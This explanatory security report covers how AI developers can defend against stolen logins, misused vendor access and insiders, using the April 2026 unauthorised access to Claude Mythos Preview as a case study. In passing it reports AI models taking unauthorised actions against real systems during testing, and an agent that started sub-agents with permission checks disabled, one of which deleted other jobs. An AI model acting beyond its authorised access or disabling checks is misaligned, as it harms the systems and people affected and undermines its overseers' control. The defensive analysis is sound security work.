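# Defending AI developers against stolen logins, misused vendor access and insiders

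## What attackers want from an AI developer, and who can reach it

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train large models and sell access to them. They face the same security problems as any technology company, plus a few that come from the models themselves. A finished model is a file that is expensive to produce but that anyone with suitable computers can run. An attacker who wants that file, or anything else the company holds, can look for a flaw in its software or sign in with a reused password, a key that a programmer left in a public file, or a contractor's account. To defend against attackers who sign in, a developer first needs to list what it holds that is worth stealing and who can already reach it.

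### What is worth taking

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The research organisation RAND devoted a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, to them because they combine the results of all the expensive parts of training (computing, data and research). It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Besides that computing, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The thief can then run the model without the developer's usage limits or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safety measures (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers'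 Internal AI Model Use*, 2026).

Using a model on the developer's own machines is less valuable to attackers, but still worthwhile, since developers usually run their strongest models internally before outsiders can buy them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and then gave it only to selected partners. Staff may also have versions without the usual safety filters. Some attackers may just want to avoid paying for computing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, relays Anthropic's argument that anyone able to hijack other people's AI agents would have a strong financial reason to do so, even just to get ordinary work done for free.

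A thief using a stolen account loses access when the developer cancels it, but keeps the answers already collected. In bulk, those answers can help train a rival model, a practice known as distillation. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it involves at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in the rival model on high-risk tasks such as coding and cyber-offence. A brief intrusion may therefore do the developer little harm, while a long one can do damage that cancelling the account won't undo.

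Training methods and code are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. A stolen method is not a working model, but a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply it can use it to improve every model they train from then on. Other thieves can sell it to someone who has those resources. Some of the most valuable methods are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call, and some lose their value within weeks as other researchers discover them.

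Customer data includes the documents, code and questions that customers send to a model, along with its replies. Here too, copying can't be undone, and the harm falls on people who had no say in the developer's security. Attackers can also target individual customers by stealing an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a service without a person signing in. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account or key to attack the customer's own systems, and caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests together over time.

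The last target is computing capacity. GPT-4 took thousands of years of processor time to train, by the estimate RAND used, and an intruder on a training cluster can run other work there at the developer's expense. Cutting off the account stops this but does not recover the lost time. An intruder with that much access can also do damage without taking anything, for example by altering training data to plant a hidden flaw in the model trained on it. For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, includes model inputs among the assets to guard.

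### How a system decides whom to let in

An identity is the account a system uses to recognise a person, a program or an AI agent and decide what it may do. Suppose a researcher wants to start a training job. She enters her account name and presents a credential, which is anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password together with a hardware key plugged into her laptop. The system checks these to confirm who she is. This is called authentication. The system then issues a session token, a temporary credential that her browser or program sends with each later request so that she doesn't have to sign in each time. At each request, the system also checks whether her account is allowed to do what she asks, which is called authorisation. If her account may start jobs but not read the finished weights, the system will refuse a request to read them even though she has signed in.

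A thief with an employee's password and hardware key can get past authentication, but how much the thief can do next depends on the account's permissions. This is why organizations practice least privilege, which means giving each identity only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts.

Attackers can also skip steps in this sequence. A session token gives access to whoever holds it until it expires or someone revokes it, so a thief who copies the token from an infected laptop needs neither the password nor the hardware key. Anthropic lists hourly re-authentication for cloud accounts with special privileges among the protections for its weights. Re-authentication limits how long such a token stays useful. API keys and OAuth grants bypass the sign-in altogether. An OAuth grant lets one application act in another on behalf of a user or organisation, as when a scheduling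 tool reads a company's calendars. The user approves the grant once, and the application keeps using it in the background, often long after the user has forgotten about it.

### Who holds access

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many employees should have authorised access to the weights. Some said the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND suggested letting people work with the weights through narrow software interfaces that make copying difficult, which would make the number matter somewhat less. Many more employees can reach code, test systems and internal models than have access to the weights.

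Contractors can far outnumber the people with access to weights. Data-labelling firms supply workers who converse with models and rate their answers, and developers train on the results. About 50,000 people had this kind of access to Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), and most could hold open-ended conversations with them. The outside firms, not Anthropic, had vetted these workers. Such work often takes place in a vendor environment, the systems an outside firm uses to do work for the developer, often with access to its models or data. Unauthorised users reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor environment in April 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

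Outside evaluators get some of the most sensitive access, because testing for dangerous abilities can mean running a model with its safeguards off. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 this way, with deliberate internet access, when the model took unauthorised actions against real targets. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes that incident, as well as three in which a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment let models reach the internet and break into real systems. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

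Cloud providers own many of the machines that run models, and their staff can physically reach those machines. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect, partly because it keeps getting new computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity. Early customers have logins to restricted models, and the security of each login depends on how well the customer protects its passwords and laptops. Software suppliers may have OAuth access to a developer's email, chat or code, or may write code that runs inside its systems. RAND counts both kinds of supplier as possible routes to the weights, even though their work may not involve models.

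A machine identity is an account used by a program, server or AI agent rather than a person. Accounts used by AI agents can have very broad access. The Next Web reported that Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal chat channels, internal documents and the company's codebase so that it could check a draft of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The model finished its review in 24 minutes. An agent like this can leak information even when no attacker is involved. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant might show users material from projects they have no permission to see. Thiergart and colleagues treat a compromised model, or a misaligned one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat.

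Without entering any system, outsiders can work out much of what an AI developer has and who can reach it. Job advertisements name the tools a company uses, suppliers publish customer lists, and passwords from old breaches stay in circulation. Open-source intelligence is the security term for information about a target gathered from public or already leaked material.

### Insiders, and outsiders who look like them

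An insider is anyone with authorised access who could misuse it, including contractors and vendors' staff. A deliberate insider intends harm, whether for money, out of a grievance or on behalf of a foreign government. A careless insider intends no harm but might paste a key into a shared document or talk too freely at a conference. An outsider has no authorised access but can use an insider's account after stealing or buying a credential, or tricking someone into giving it up, often helped by somebody's carelessness. An insider-style threat is any attacker who acts through valid access, whether as a real insider or with a stolen identity.

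Suppose a code repository's log records a researcher's account downloading an entire project at two in the morning. The researcher may be about to take the work to a competitor, or she may be copying files to a home computer, against the rules, to meet a deadline. Someone in another country may also be using her session token. The log records the account, the time, the action and perhaps the device and network address, and in all three cases the account is valid and has permission. An unfamiliar device or address would suggest a thief, but employees also buy new laptops and travel, and a thief who controls the researcher's own laptop will appear under its usual address.

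AI agents make the record even harder to interpret. ai.rud.is recounts an incident from Anthropic's report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff learned of the agents from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it was not monitoring these agents, so it has no record to check that belief against.

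Carelessness matters most because it lets in attackers with little skill. The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even amateurs could feasibly use exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and social engineering (tricking people into giving access), since these routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. These judgments are expert opinion about what attackers could do, not a count of actual attacks.

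The overlap between insiders and impostors helps defenders because, as RAND observes, measures that restrain a dishonest employee also restrain a stranger using an honest employee's account. This is one reason for the design rule called "assume breach", under which defences must still limit harm when an attacker already controls a valid account or machine.

### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 RAND report also introduced the scale that developers and policymakers now use to discuss how well a model is protected. RAND used interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers each level should stop. The team sizes and budgets below come from RAND's definitions of those attackers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

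- **SL1** should stop amateurs, such as a single person with limited expertise, several days to spend and up to $1,000.
- **SL2** should stop most opportunistic professionals, such as one capable hacker working for several weeks with up to $10,000.
- **SL3** should stop cybercrime syndicates of about ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million, and also insiders, who have far less money but start with real access.
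- **SL4** should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, on the scale of 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million.
- **SL5** could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, on the scale of 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion.

The levels are cumulative, and the important step for stolen access is from SL2 to SL3. The first two levels include good protection of the login, with multifactor authentication and, at SL2, hardware keys for sensitive actions. But SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3 the defender has to assume that attackers have access nobody expected, so the level adds measures such as an insider-threat programme and multiparty authorisation. The simplest form of multiparty authorisation is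 two-party approval, where a second authorised person must consent to a sensitive action. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. These are a strict form of egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time.

Developers' own labels do not map neatly onto this scale. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard has a similar name to SL3, but it is far from clear that it would cover RAND's example of an SL3 insider, a senior member of the research team. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the standard's list of attackers in scope, which includes criminal groups, corporate spies and "internal employees". But according to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 risk report places sophisticated insiders outside the standard, along with state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic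 adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard that would cover these attackers.

A developer can also be at different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale to training methods and give the example of a company that aims for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its methods. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The task force behind the draft by Thiergart and colleagues wants developers to have that option by 2028 or 2029, and the draft's first version focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting.

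## A contractor's access and public clues: the Claude Mythos Preview case

In April 2026 a handful of hobbyists spent about two weeks using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. By the first public account, one of them already had access to Anthropic's models through contract work, and the group found the new model by guessing its location. Neither step required rare skill, so the case illustrates how ordinary access and small pieces of leaked information can together expose a restricted model. The facts are unclear, however, because Anthropic later described an incident from the same month that differs in several details and may or may not be the same event.

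### From launch to disclosure

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated the same day, describes it as the company's most capable model so far. Selected partners, including large technology companies, got access for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Members of a private channel on Discord, a chat service, were using the model the same day. The public learned of this two weeks later, on 21 April, from Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. SiliconANGLE reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. This is good evidence that the group had the model, but the explanation of how it got the model comes mostly from one person.

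The channel's members look for information about unreleased AI models. According to Gizmodo, they run bots to search GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. One member worked for an outside firm that evaluates Anthropic's models. This person had permission through the firm to use Anthropic models and the software for evaluating them, according to a Bloomberg passage that Tymoteusz quotes in an online forum post. Bloomberg withheld the firm's name for security reasons.

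That permission evidently did not reveal where Mythos Preview was hosted, because the group had to make what Bloomberg called an educated guess at its online location. The members knew the format Anthropic had used for other models because of a recent data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI models and works with several leading developers. Fortune (2026) describes the leaked material more loosely, as knowledge of Anthropic's past practices. Tech Brew (2026) says more specifically that the group guessed a web address from Anthropic's naming conventions.

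Bloomberg's source said the group kept using the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. One use, according to Tech Brew, was building simple websites. A member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models, which would make the exposure much wider if true.

Anthropic responded that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", as Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported on 22 April. The company said it had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or reached Anthropic's own systems. It did not confirm how the group got in.

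If Bloomberg's source is right, the contractor was an insider, and the other members were outsiders using an insider's access. In RAND's terms, they seem to have had the skills and budget of the amateurs SL1 should stop, but a kind of access that defenders don't plan for until SL3.

### Anthropic's account from August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the dangers its models pose, came out four months later. It covers an incident in April that ai.rud.is and The Next Web both summarise. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform, the software such workers use for their tasks, to get an API key, which they used on models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For roughly two of them, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the automated filters that normally block help with biological weapons.

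Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the flaw the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. The contractors' requests went through the vendor environment, not the interface paying customers use.

Anthropic says it took 90 minutes to respond after learning of the problem. That is fast, but Mythos Preview had already been exposed for more than 12 days. The tip came from outside the company, so apparently Anthropic's own monitoring either raised no alarm or raised one that nobody acted on.

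In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, thezvi says the incident appears in the section on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk of that kind of misuse to be low. thezvi agrees, but would worry far more that somebody had collected the model's answers to train another model.

Anthropic puts the threshold for a successful distillation attack at roughly 10,000 transcripts, which allows a rough check on that worry. To reach that number, five people typing by hand would each need to hold about 140 conversations a day for two weeks, which is unlikely for a few hobbyists making websites. A script with an API key could do it easily. The number of requests made with the key would largely settle the matter, but neither ai.rud.is nor The Next Web reports it.

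### One incident or two

The two accounts overlap in time and place but differ on who was involved and how they got in.

| | Bloomberg's source, April | Anthropic's report, as relayed by ai.rud.is and The Next Web, August |
|---|---|---|
| People | A handful of Discord users, one of them a contractor | A few contractors |
| Employer | A firm that evaluates Anthropic's models | Data-labelling vendors |
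| Way in | The contractor's existing access, plus a guess at the model's location | An API key obtained through a flaw in a data collection platform |
| Duration | From 7 April, with regular use afterwards | Several weeks, with Mythos Preview reachable for about two |
| Other models | A member claimed access to some unreleased ones | The key worked on several models |
| Location | A third-party vendor environment | The vendor environment |

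The timing is the best reason to think the accounts describe the same event. Two weeks after the 7 April launch was 21 April, the day Bloomberg published. The outside tip might even have been a reporter's request for comment, though that is speculation.

The two methods could also fit together. A program that calls a model usually has to send both a key and the model's name. The contractors could have obtained the key through the platform's flaw and the name from the format in Mercor's leaked data. Bloomberg's source might then have described the access as permission that came with the job and left out the flaw. "Evaluating" models could be a loose description of rating their answers. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* reports that unauthorised users exploited vendors' shared accounts and API keys. This would bring the two versions closer,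 but it is second-hand and needs confirmation.

However, there may have been two separate incidents. An evaluation firm and a data-labelling vendor are usually different businesses, and a person who already has permission has no need to exploit a flaw. None of the three summaries of Anthropic's account (ai.rud.is, The Next Web and thezvi) connects it to the Discord group. A single incident is the simpler explanation, but it is unconfirmed. Two incidents would be worse for Anthropic, because outsiders would have reached its most restricted model by two separate routes in the same month.

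It is also unknown which firm was involved, whether the contractor gave the others a credential or ran requests for them, and whether the members kept the model's answers. Other people may have used the same route without telling a journalist. Tech Brew points out that if one group of Discord users got in, another could have too.

### Was the guessable name the fault?

Shane Fry, chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, said in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* that the users had got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". If that were the whole problem, Anthropic could have prevented it by choosing a name that nobody could guess.

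A request to a server that runs models typically contains a credential, the name of a model and the prompt. Suppose a contractor's key covers two older models, and the contractor enters the name of a third. If the server checks what the key permits as well as whether it is valid, it rejects the request, even if the name is correct. If it checks only that the key is valid, any valid key gives access to every model on the server, and the newest model is safe only while few people know its name. Security engineers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. It has been familiar in web software for decades. In a common example, a customer changes the account number in a web address and sees somebody else's bill.

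Bloomberg's account suggests a failure of this kind. The group had to guess where to find Mythos Preview. If the contractor's assignment had included the model, somebody would presumably have told the contractor where it was, so Anthropic probably didn't intend the access. The guess worked, so the server probably didn't check whether the contractor was allowed to use the model. Or the server may have checked, but somebody had given the firm's accounts permission to use every model available for evaluation. Either way, the fault was in the authorisation. The same is true of the August account, in which a key from a data-labelling platform opened a model that had nothing to do with the contractors' work.

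Names that are hard to guess can help, but a developer should expect them to delay an intruder at best, and rely on the permission check to keep the intruder out. The Discord group had to guess, and a random string in the address might well have kept it out on 7 April. Adding one also takes almost no effort. However, engineers at every partner company need the name to use the model, and once they put it into their programs, it can end up in shared code, error messages and screenshots. The developer then can't take it back from one person without changing it for everyone, or tell from a request whether the sender was supposed to know it. With individual credentials, the developer can withdraw one person's access and tell whether a request uses a credential that was issued to the sender.

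Guessing model names is less useful to an attacker if the server returns the same error for a model that doesn't exist and for one the user isn't allowed to access. Otherwise the attacker can try a hundred names and learn from the error messages which are real.

A developer can also use a predictable naming format to detect guessing, by registering false model names that follow it. Hardly anyone would request one of these names without guessing, so a single request justifies an alarm. Anthropic (2026) lists similar decoys, including fake model weights, among the October 2024 security plans on its Responsible Scaling Policy page.

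### Controls for the other links

Even with a sound permission check, somebody has to decide which accounts go on each model's list. According to the August account, the route was open for several weeks and Mythos Preview was on it for about two, so somebody had probably connected the new model to a route already in use. If so, every key that worked on that route gained access to Mythos Preview then, without anyone deciding to grant it.

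To prevent this, a developer can start each restricted model with an empty list of permitted accounts and require two people to approve every addition. It should also test the restriction by signing in with an ordinary contractor's account and requesting the new model by its exact name. The test has to come before the announcement because the intruders in this case arrived on the first day. These controls add work because evaluators change models often and somebody must keep the lists current. Attaching permissions to a project with an end date reduces that work because they then expire automatically.

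The platform flaw mattered because exploiting it produced an API key that gave more access than the platform needed. Contractors who rate a model's answers don't need an API key. The platform's server can hold the key and pass their prompts along, so the key never reaches a contractor's browser. Because some flaws would still expose the key, it should work only for the models in the current project.

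The Discord users who weren't contractors raise a different problem, because a valid credential worked for people it hadn't been issued to. Anthropic already had suitable tools for this. ai.rud.is lists ten controls that protect Anthropic's model weights, including authorisation of individual devices and network rules that reject privileged operations from unapproved locations. The weights stayed safe in April. Similar controls on the vendor route might have blocked an outsider's computer even if it used a contractor's credential.

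Such rules are harder to apply to data-labelling work, which people often do at home on their own machines. Tying the credential to a registered device suits these workers better than restricting network addresses, though it adds support work whenever somebody replaces a laptop. Neither measure would stop a contractor from using a registered machine to run requests for friends in a chat channel. To guard against that, the developer has to limit what the contractor can access.

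Anthropic's 2024 plans included detailed permissions for each role and a structured programme against insider threats, but Anthropic described them in terms of employees. A contractor at another company may have a similar login without appearing in the developer's employment records, which such a programme relies on, so the developer needs its own list of the people who use each vendor account. If a vendor's staff share one account, the developer can't make that list, and it can't remove one person's access without removing everyone's.

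A developer can't take back information that a supplier such as Mercor has lost, but it can send suppliers less to begin with. A firm that rates answers may need a label for each model, but the label can be arbitrary instead of the name used in the developer's systems. After a breach, the developer should ask the supplier exactly which names, addresses and credentials were in the stolen files, then plan as though every attacker has them. Changing the naming format before the next launch is easy and would have made this group's guess harder, but it is the weakest of these measures because the next supplier may leak the new format.

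In the last stage, the access continued for two weeks. According to the August account, the contractors used models outside their assigned work, which a developer can look for without knowing anyone's motives. Comparing a daily list of which keys had called which models with the list of current assignments would have shown the mismatch at once.

The permission check for each model is the first of these controls to fix, because it would probably have stopped the access whichever account of events is right.

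### Auditing what outsiders can find

The Discord group did its research with internet search tools that cybersecurity researchers often use, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. A developer can run the same searches on itself in an open-source intelligence audit. Staff or hired testers collect what outsiders could learn about the company, identify what would help an attacker, and deal with those items first.

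It helps to search twice. The first tester knows nothing about the company's internal systems, so they start from its public name and follow whatever turns up. The second has inside knowledge and searches for naming formats, the addresses of vendor portals, project code names, and the names of suppliers and evaluators. The second tester should be careful where they type these terms, because entering the name of an unreleased model into an outside search service reveals it to that service. It is safer to search for the general format, or to download the public data and search it privately.

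The company should search public code first, since the group's bots were already looking there. The search should cover the company's own projects, its employees' personal projects, and those of vendors and customers. An attacker could use details such as keys, internal web addresses, and model names in configuration files and test scripts. Deleting a line from the current version of a file doesn't remove it from the project's history or from other people's copies.

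Certificate logs are a less well-known source of clues. When a website offers an encrypted connection, it presents a certificate used to verify its address. The authorities that issue certificates for the public web record them in logs that anyone can search, so that fraudulent certificates can be found. The logs also reveal the full address of any server for which a company has obtained an ordinary certificate, sometimes before the server is in use. If an engineer sets up a test site with a model's code name in its address, the name may be public within minutes, and nobody can delete the entry. A developer can keep such names out of the logs by choosing neutral addresses, issuing its own certificates for internal systems, or using a wildcard certificate, which covers all the addresses under one domain without listing them. However, a thief who steals a wildcard certificate's private key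 may be able to impersonate every one of those sites.

Job adverts can reveal a team's current project as well as its tools. Staff profiles on professional networking sites show who runs which system, and contractors often list the AI developers they have worked for. An attacker can combine these details to choose whom to approach and what to say. The audit should include vendors' adverts and staff profiles, because a labelling or evaluation firm may describe its client's work more freely than the client does.

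Finally, testers should check earlier leaks, which were the most important source in the Mythos Preview case. These include files stolen from suppliers and passwords from breaches at unrelated websites. Testers should get this material from the supplier or a lawful breach-monitoring service, because buying it from criminals rewards the theft and may be illegal.

A thorough search will produce far more findings than anyone can fix, and most will be harmless. The most useful way to rank them is by what each would let a person with valid access do. Testers can find this out by signing in with a test account that has an ordinary contractor's permissions and trying to use what they found. They should also try findings in combination, since a naming format is of little use without an address to send it to. The examples below are illustrative and are listed from most to least urgent.

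| Find | What a contractor with a valid login could do with it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A working API key in public code | Use whatever the key opens, as could anyone else | Revoke the key, check the logs for past use, then delete it from the code |
| The naming format for unreleased models | Request a model outside the assignment, if the server doesn't check permissions for each model | Fix the permission check, then consider changing the format |
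| The address of an internal tool in a certificate log | Try the contractor's login there | Restrict the tool to named accounts and registered devices |
| A profile showing who administers the evaluation platform | Write a convincing request for wider access | Train support staff not to accept such knowledge as proof of identity |
| A job advert naming a common database product | Very little | Leave it alone |

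The naming format belongs at the top of this table if the test account can reach an unreleased model. That would be a serious security hole, and the developer should delay any launch until it has closed it. If the server denies access, the format matters little and belongs at the bottom.

Removing exposed information is worth doing when it is quick, but it seldom works completely, because certificate logs are permanent, public code has copies, and nobody can take back a stolen file. In most cases, the developer therefore has to change the system so that someone with both the information and a valid login still can't get any further. Revoking a key does this immediately. Fixing a permission check takes longer but also protects against names that leak later.

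The list of findings needs its own protection, since an attacker could use it to decide where to start. Only the people making the repairs should be able to read it. After each repair, the testers should repeat the experiment to confirm that the repair worked.

Searches of public code and certificate logs can run automatically every day. The full audit is worth repeating before each restricted release, when a new vendor gets access, and after any supplier reports a breach. If Anthropic had run this audit between the Mercor breach and 7 April, its testers would have had good reason to list the naming format and try it from a contractor's account. Whether anyone did so is not public. Even a good audit will miss what people share in closed groups like the Discord channel, so a developer should assume that outsiders know somewhat more than its testers found.

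## How often stolen or misused access is the way in

The newest general figures come from two large breach studies from 2026. In both, exploited software flaws are the most common way in, at just under a third of cases, and stolen credentials come well behind. These figures don't quite support what security vendors often say, that attackers now log in instead of breaking in. The claim holds up better for attacks on cloud systems, which AI developers use heavily, and for the few publicly known incidents at AI developers themselves.

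### Software flaws lead the general statistics

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations contributed cases, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate intrusions. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if data definitely reached somebody unauthorised. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers only intrusions that the Google-owned company investigated for clients in 2025. Both reports give how the attacker first got in, where investigators could identify this.

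| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Phishing, mostly by email | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Live deception, mostly by phone | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Compromise of a third party | Counted separately | 5% | 17% |
| Insider | Left out | 6% | 14% |

A phishing message tricks its recipient into giving up a password or running a malicious program. In live deception, the attacker talks the victim into doing this, for example by posing as a colleague on the phone. The columns don't add up to 100% because they leave out some routes. In 10% of Mandiant's cases, for example, the intruder took over access that another group had already gained, and that group may have got in by any of these routes. Verizon's shares exclude breaches caused by staff errors or insiders misusing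 their access.

In Verizon's figures for how attackers get in, exploited flaws rose from 20% to 31% in a year, while stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%. Part of that fall is because Verizon now lists live deception as a separate way in. Under the old method, stolen credentials would have been at 16%, still far behind exploited flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this is the first time in the report's 19-year history that stolen credentials haven't ranked first.

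Verizon's main explanation is that organisations are slow to fix flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws found on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon also expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns. This may have raised the share for exploited flaws somewhat, because a single flaw in a popular product can produce hundreds of victims in such a campaign. But Mandiant found almost the same share in its own cases, where exploited flaws have been the most common way in for six years.

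### One breach can fit several categories

Suppose an attacker phones a company's help desk, pretends to be a locked-out engineer, persuades the staff to reset the password, and then signs in as the engineer. Mandiant would probably classify this as voice phishing, and Verizon as pretexting, its name for live deception. Neither would list stolen credentials as the first way in, even though the attacker used a valid account from the start.

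An attacker may also use a flaw to get into one server, find an administrator's password there, and use it to reach everything else. This counts as an exploited flaw, even though the password enabled most of the damage. When Verizon counts credential abuse at any stage of a breach, its share of breaches rises from 13% to 39%, higher than for any other route Verizon tracks.

Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) uses a still wider definition and finds that identity weaknesses "played a material role" in almost 90% of the company's investigations. This much larger figure is compatible with the others, because an account with needless permissions can make a breach worse however the breach began. But it is weak evidence of how attackers get in, and Palo Alto Networks sells identity security products.

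Third-party involvement is the easiest figure to misread. Verizon puts it at 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier, while Mandiant attributes only 5% of its cases to a third-party compromise. Verizon includes breaches in which the attacker

- exploits a flaw or a planted back door in a vendor's product,
- steals data that a vendor stores for the victim, or
- uses a vendor's connection or credentials to enter the victim's systems.

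Verizon says most breaches through a single exploited flaw count as third-party breaches, because companies buy most of their software. Its percentages imply that about 6,200 breaches began with an exploited flaw and about 10,700 involved a third party. If at least half of the exploited-flaw breaches also involved a third party, they make up between 30% and 60% of the third-party total. The share of breaches in which somebody came in through a supplier's login must therefore be a good deal lower than the 48% that involved a third party. Mandiant's 5% is closer to measuring that share, since it covers attackers who use a foothold in one organisation to get into another.

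A fairer test of the claim adds up the routes that depend on deceiving people or misusing access. In Verizon's data, phishing, live deception and stolen credentials total 35%, compared with 31% for flaws. In Mandiant's data, those three plus insiders and third parties total 37%, compared with 32% for flaws. These totals overstate the support for the claim, because some phishing delivers malicious software without stealing a login. For organisations in general, the two kinds of route are therefore about equally common, and identity is not clearly the weakest point.

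### In the cloud, access comes first

The order is different in Mandiant's cloud cases, where only 6% began with an exploited flaw and 85% began with phishing, live deception, stolen credentials, an insider or a third party. One likely reason is that cloud providers fix much of the underlying software themselves and leave customers to manage accounts and permissions. Verizon traces many of the prominent cloud incidents of 2025 to missing multifactor authentication, credentials that nobody had replaced, and accounts with more permissions than they needed.

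Suppliers are slow to fix login and permission problems. Only 23% of the third-party organisations in one of Verizon's datasets had fixed every case of missing or badly configured multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts. For weak passwords and excessive permissions, it took almost eight months to fix half of the cases.

A 2025 campaign against users of Drift, a sales tool made by Salesloft, shows why this matters to a supplier's customers. Attackers obtained the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, an online service for managing sales, and used the tokens to copy the customers' data. The victims had no flaw of their own to repair, but they could have given Drift less access or watched for unusual downloads.

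The cloud column probably describes an AI developer better than the general column does. The flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, running on servers that anyone on the internet could reach. A young company that rents most of its office software as online services may have few such servers, and it probably has many contractors and connected applications. But AI developers also run large computing clusters and write many internal tools, which have flaws of their own. Neither study gives separate figures for AI developers, and the only direct evidence is a short list of incidents.

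### Publicly known incidents at AI developers

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The intruder reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not announce it publicly, on the grounds that nobody had taken customer or partner information. They believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI. How the intruder got in is still not public, so the case is not evidence for or against the claim about stolen access.

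The table includes this case and 13 others, some of which were accidents with no known attacker. The list is incomplete, particularly for suppliers.

| Date | Developer or supplier | First way in | What was reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | An engineer's own access | Confidential files on AI computing systems | Google's internal investigation |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Not public | Staff discussions on an internal forum | Press report in July 2024 |
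| March 2023 | Meta | Apparently a recipient with research access | Weights of the LLaMA models | Copies appeared online |
| November 2023 – January 2024 | Microsoft | A guessed password on an old test account | Email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff | Microsoft detected it |
| January 2024 | Anthropic | A contractor sent a file to the wrong party | Some customers' names and balances | Anthropic told the customers |
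| January 2024 | Mistral | An employee of an early-access customer | Weights of an older model | A copy appeared online |
| May 2024 | Hugging Face | Not public | Keys and other secrets stored by users | Hugging Face detected it |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | A database open to the internet with no password | Chat histories and secret keys | Outside researchers found it |
| March–April 2025 | xAI | An API key that an employee left in public code | Private and unreleased models | Outside researchers found it |
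| November 2025 | OpenAI, through its supplier Mixpanel | Apparently text-message phishing at Mixpanel | Names and email addresses of API customers | Mixpanel detected it |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | A content system that made files public by default | Close to 3,000 unpublished files | Outside researchers and a journalist |
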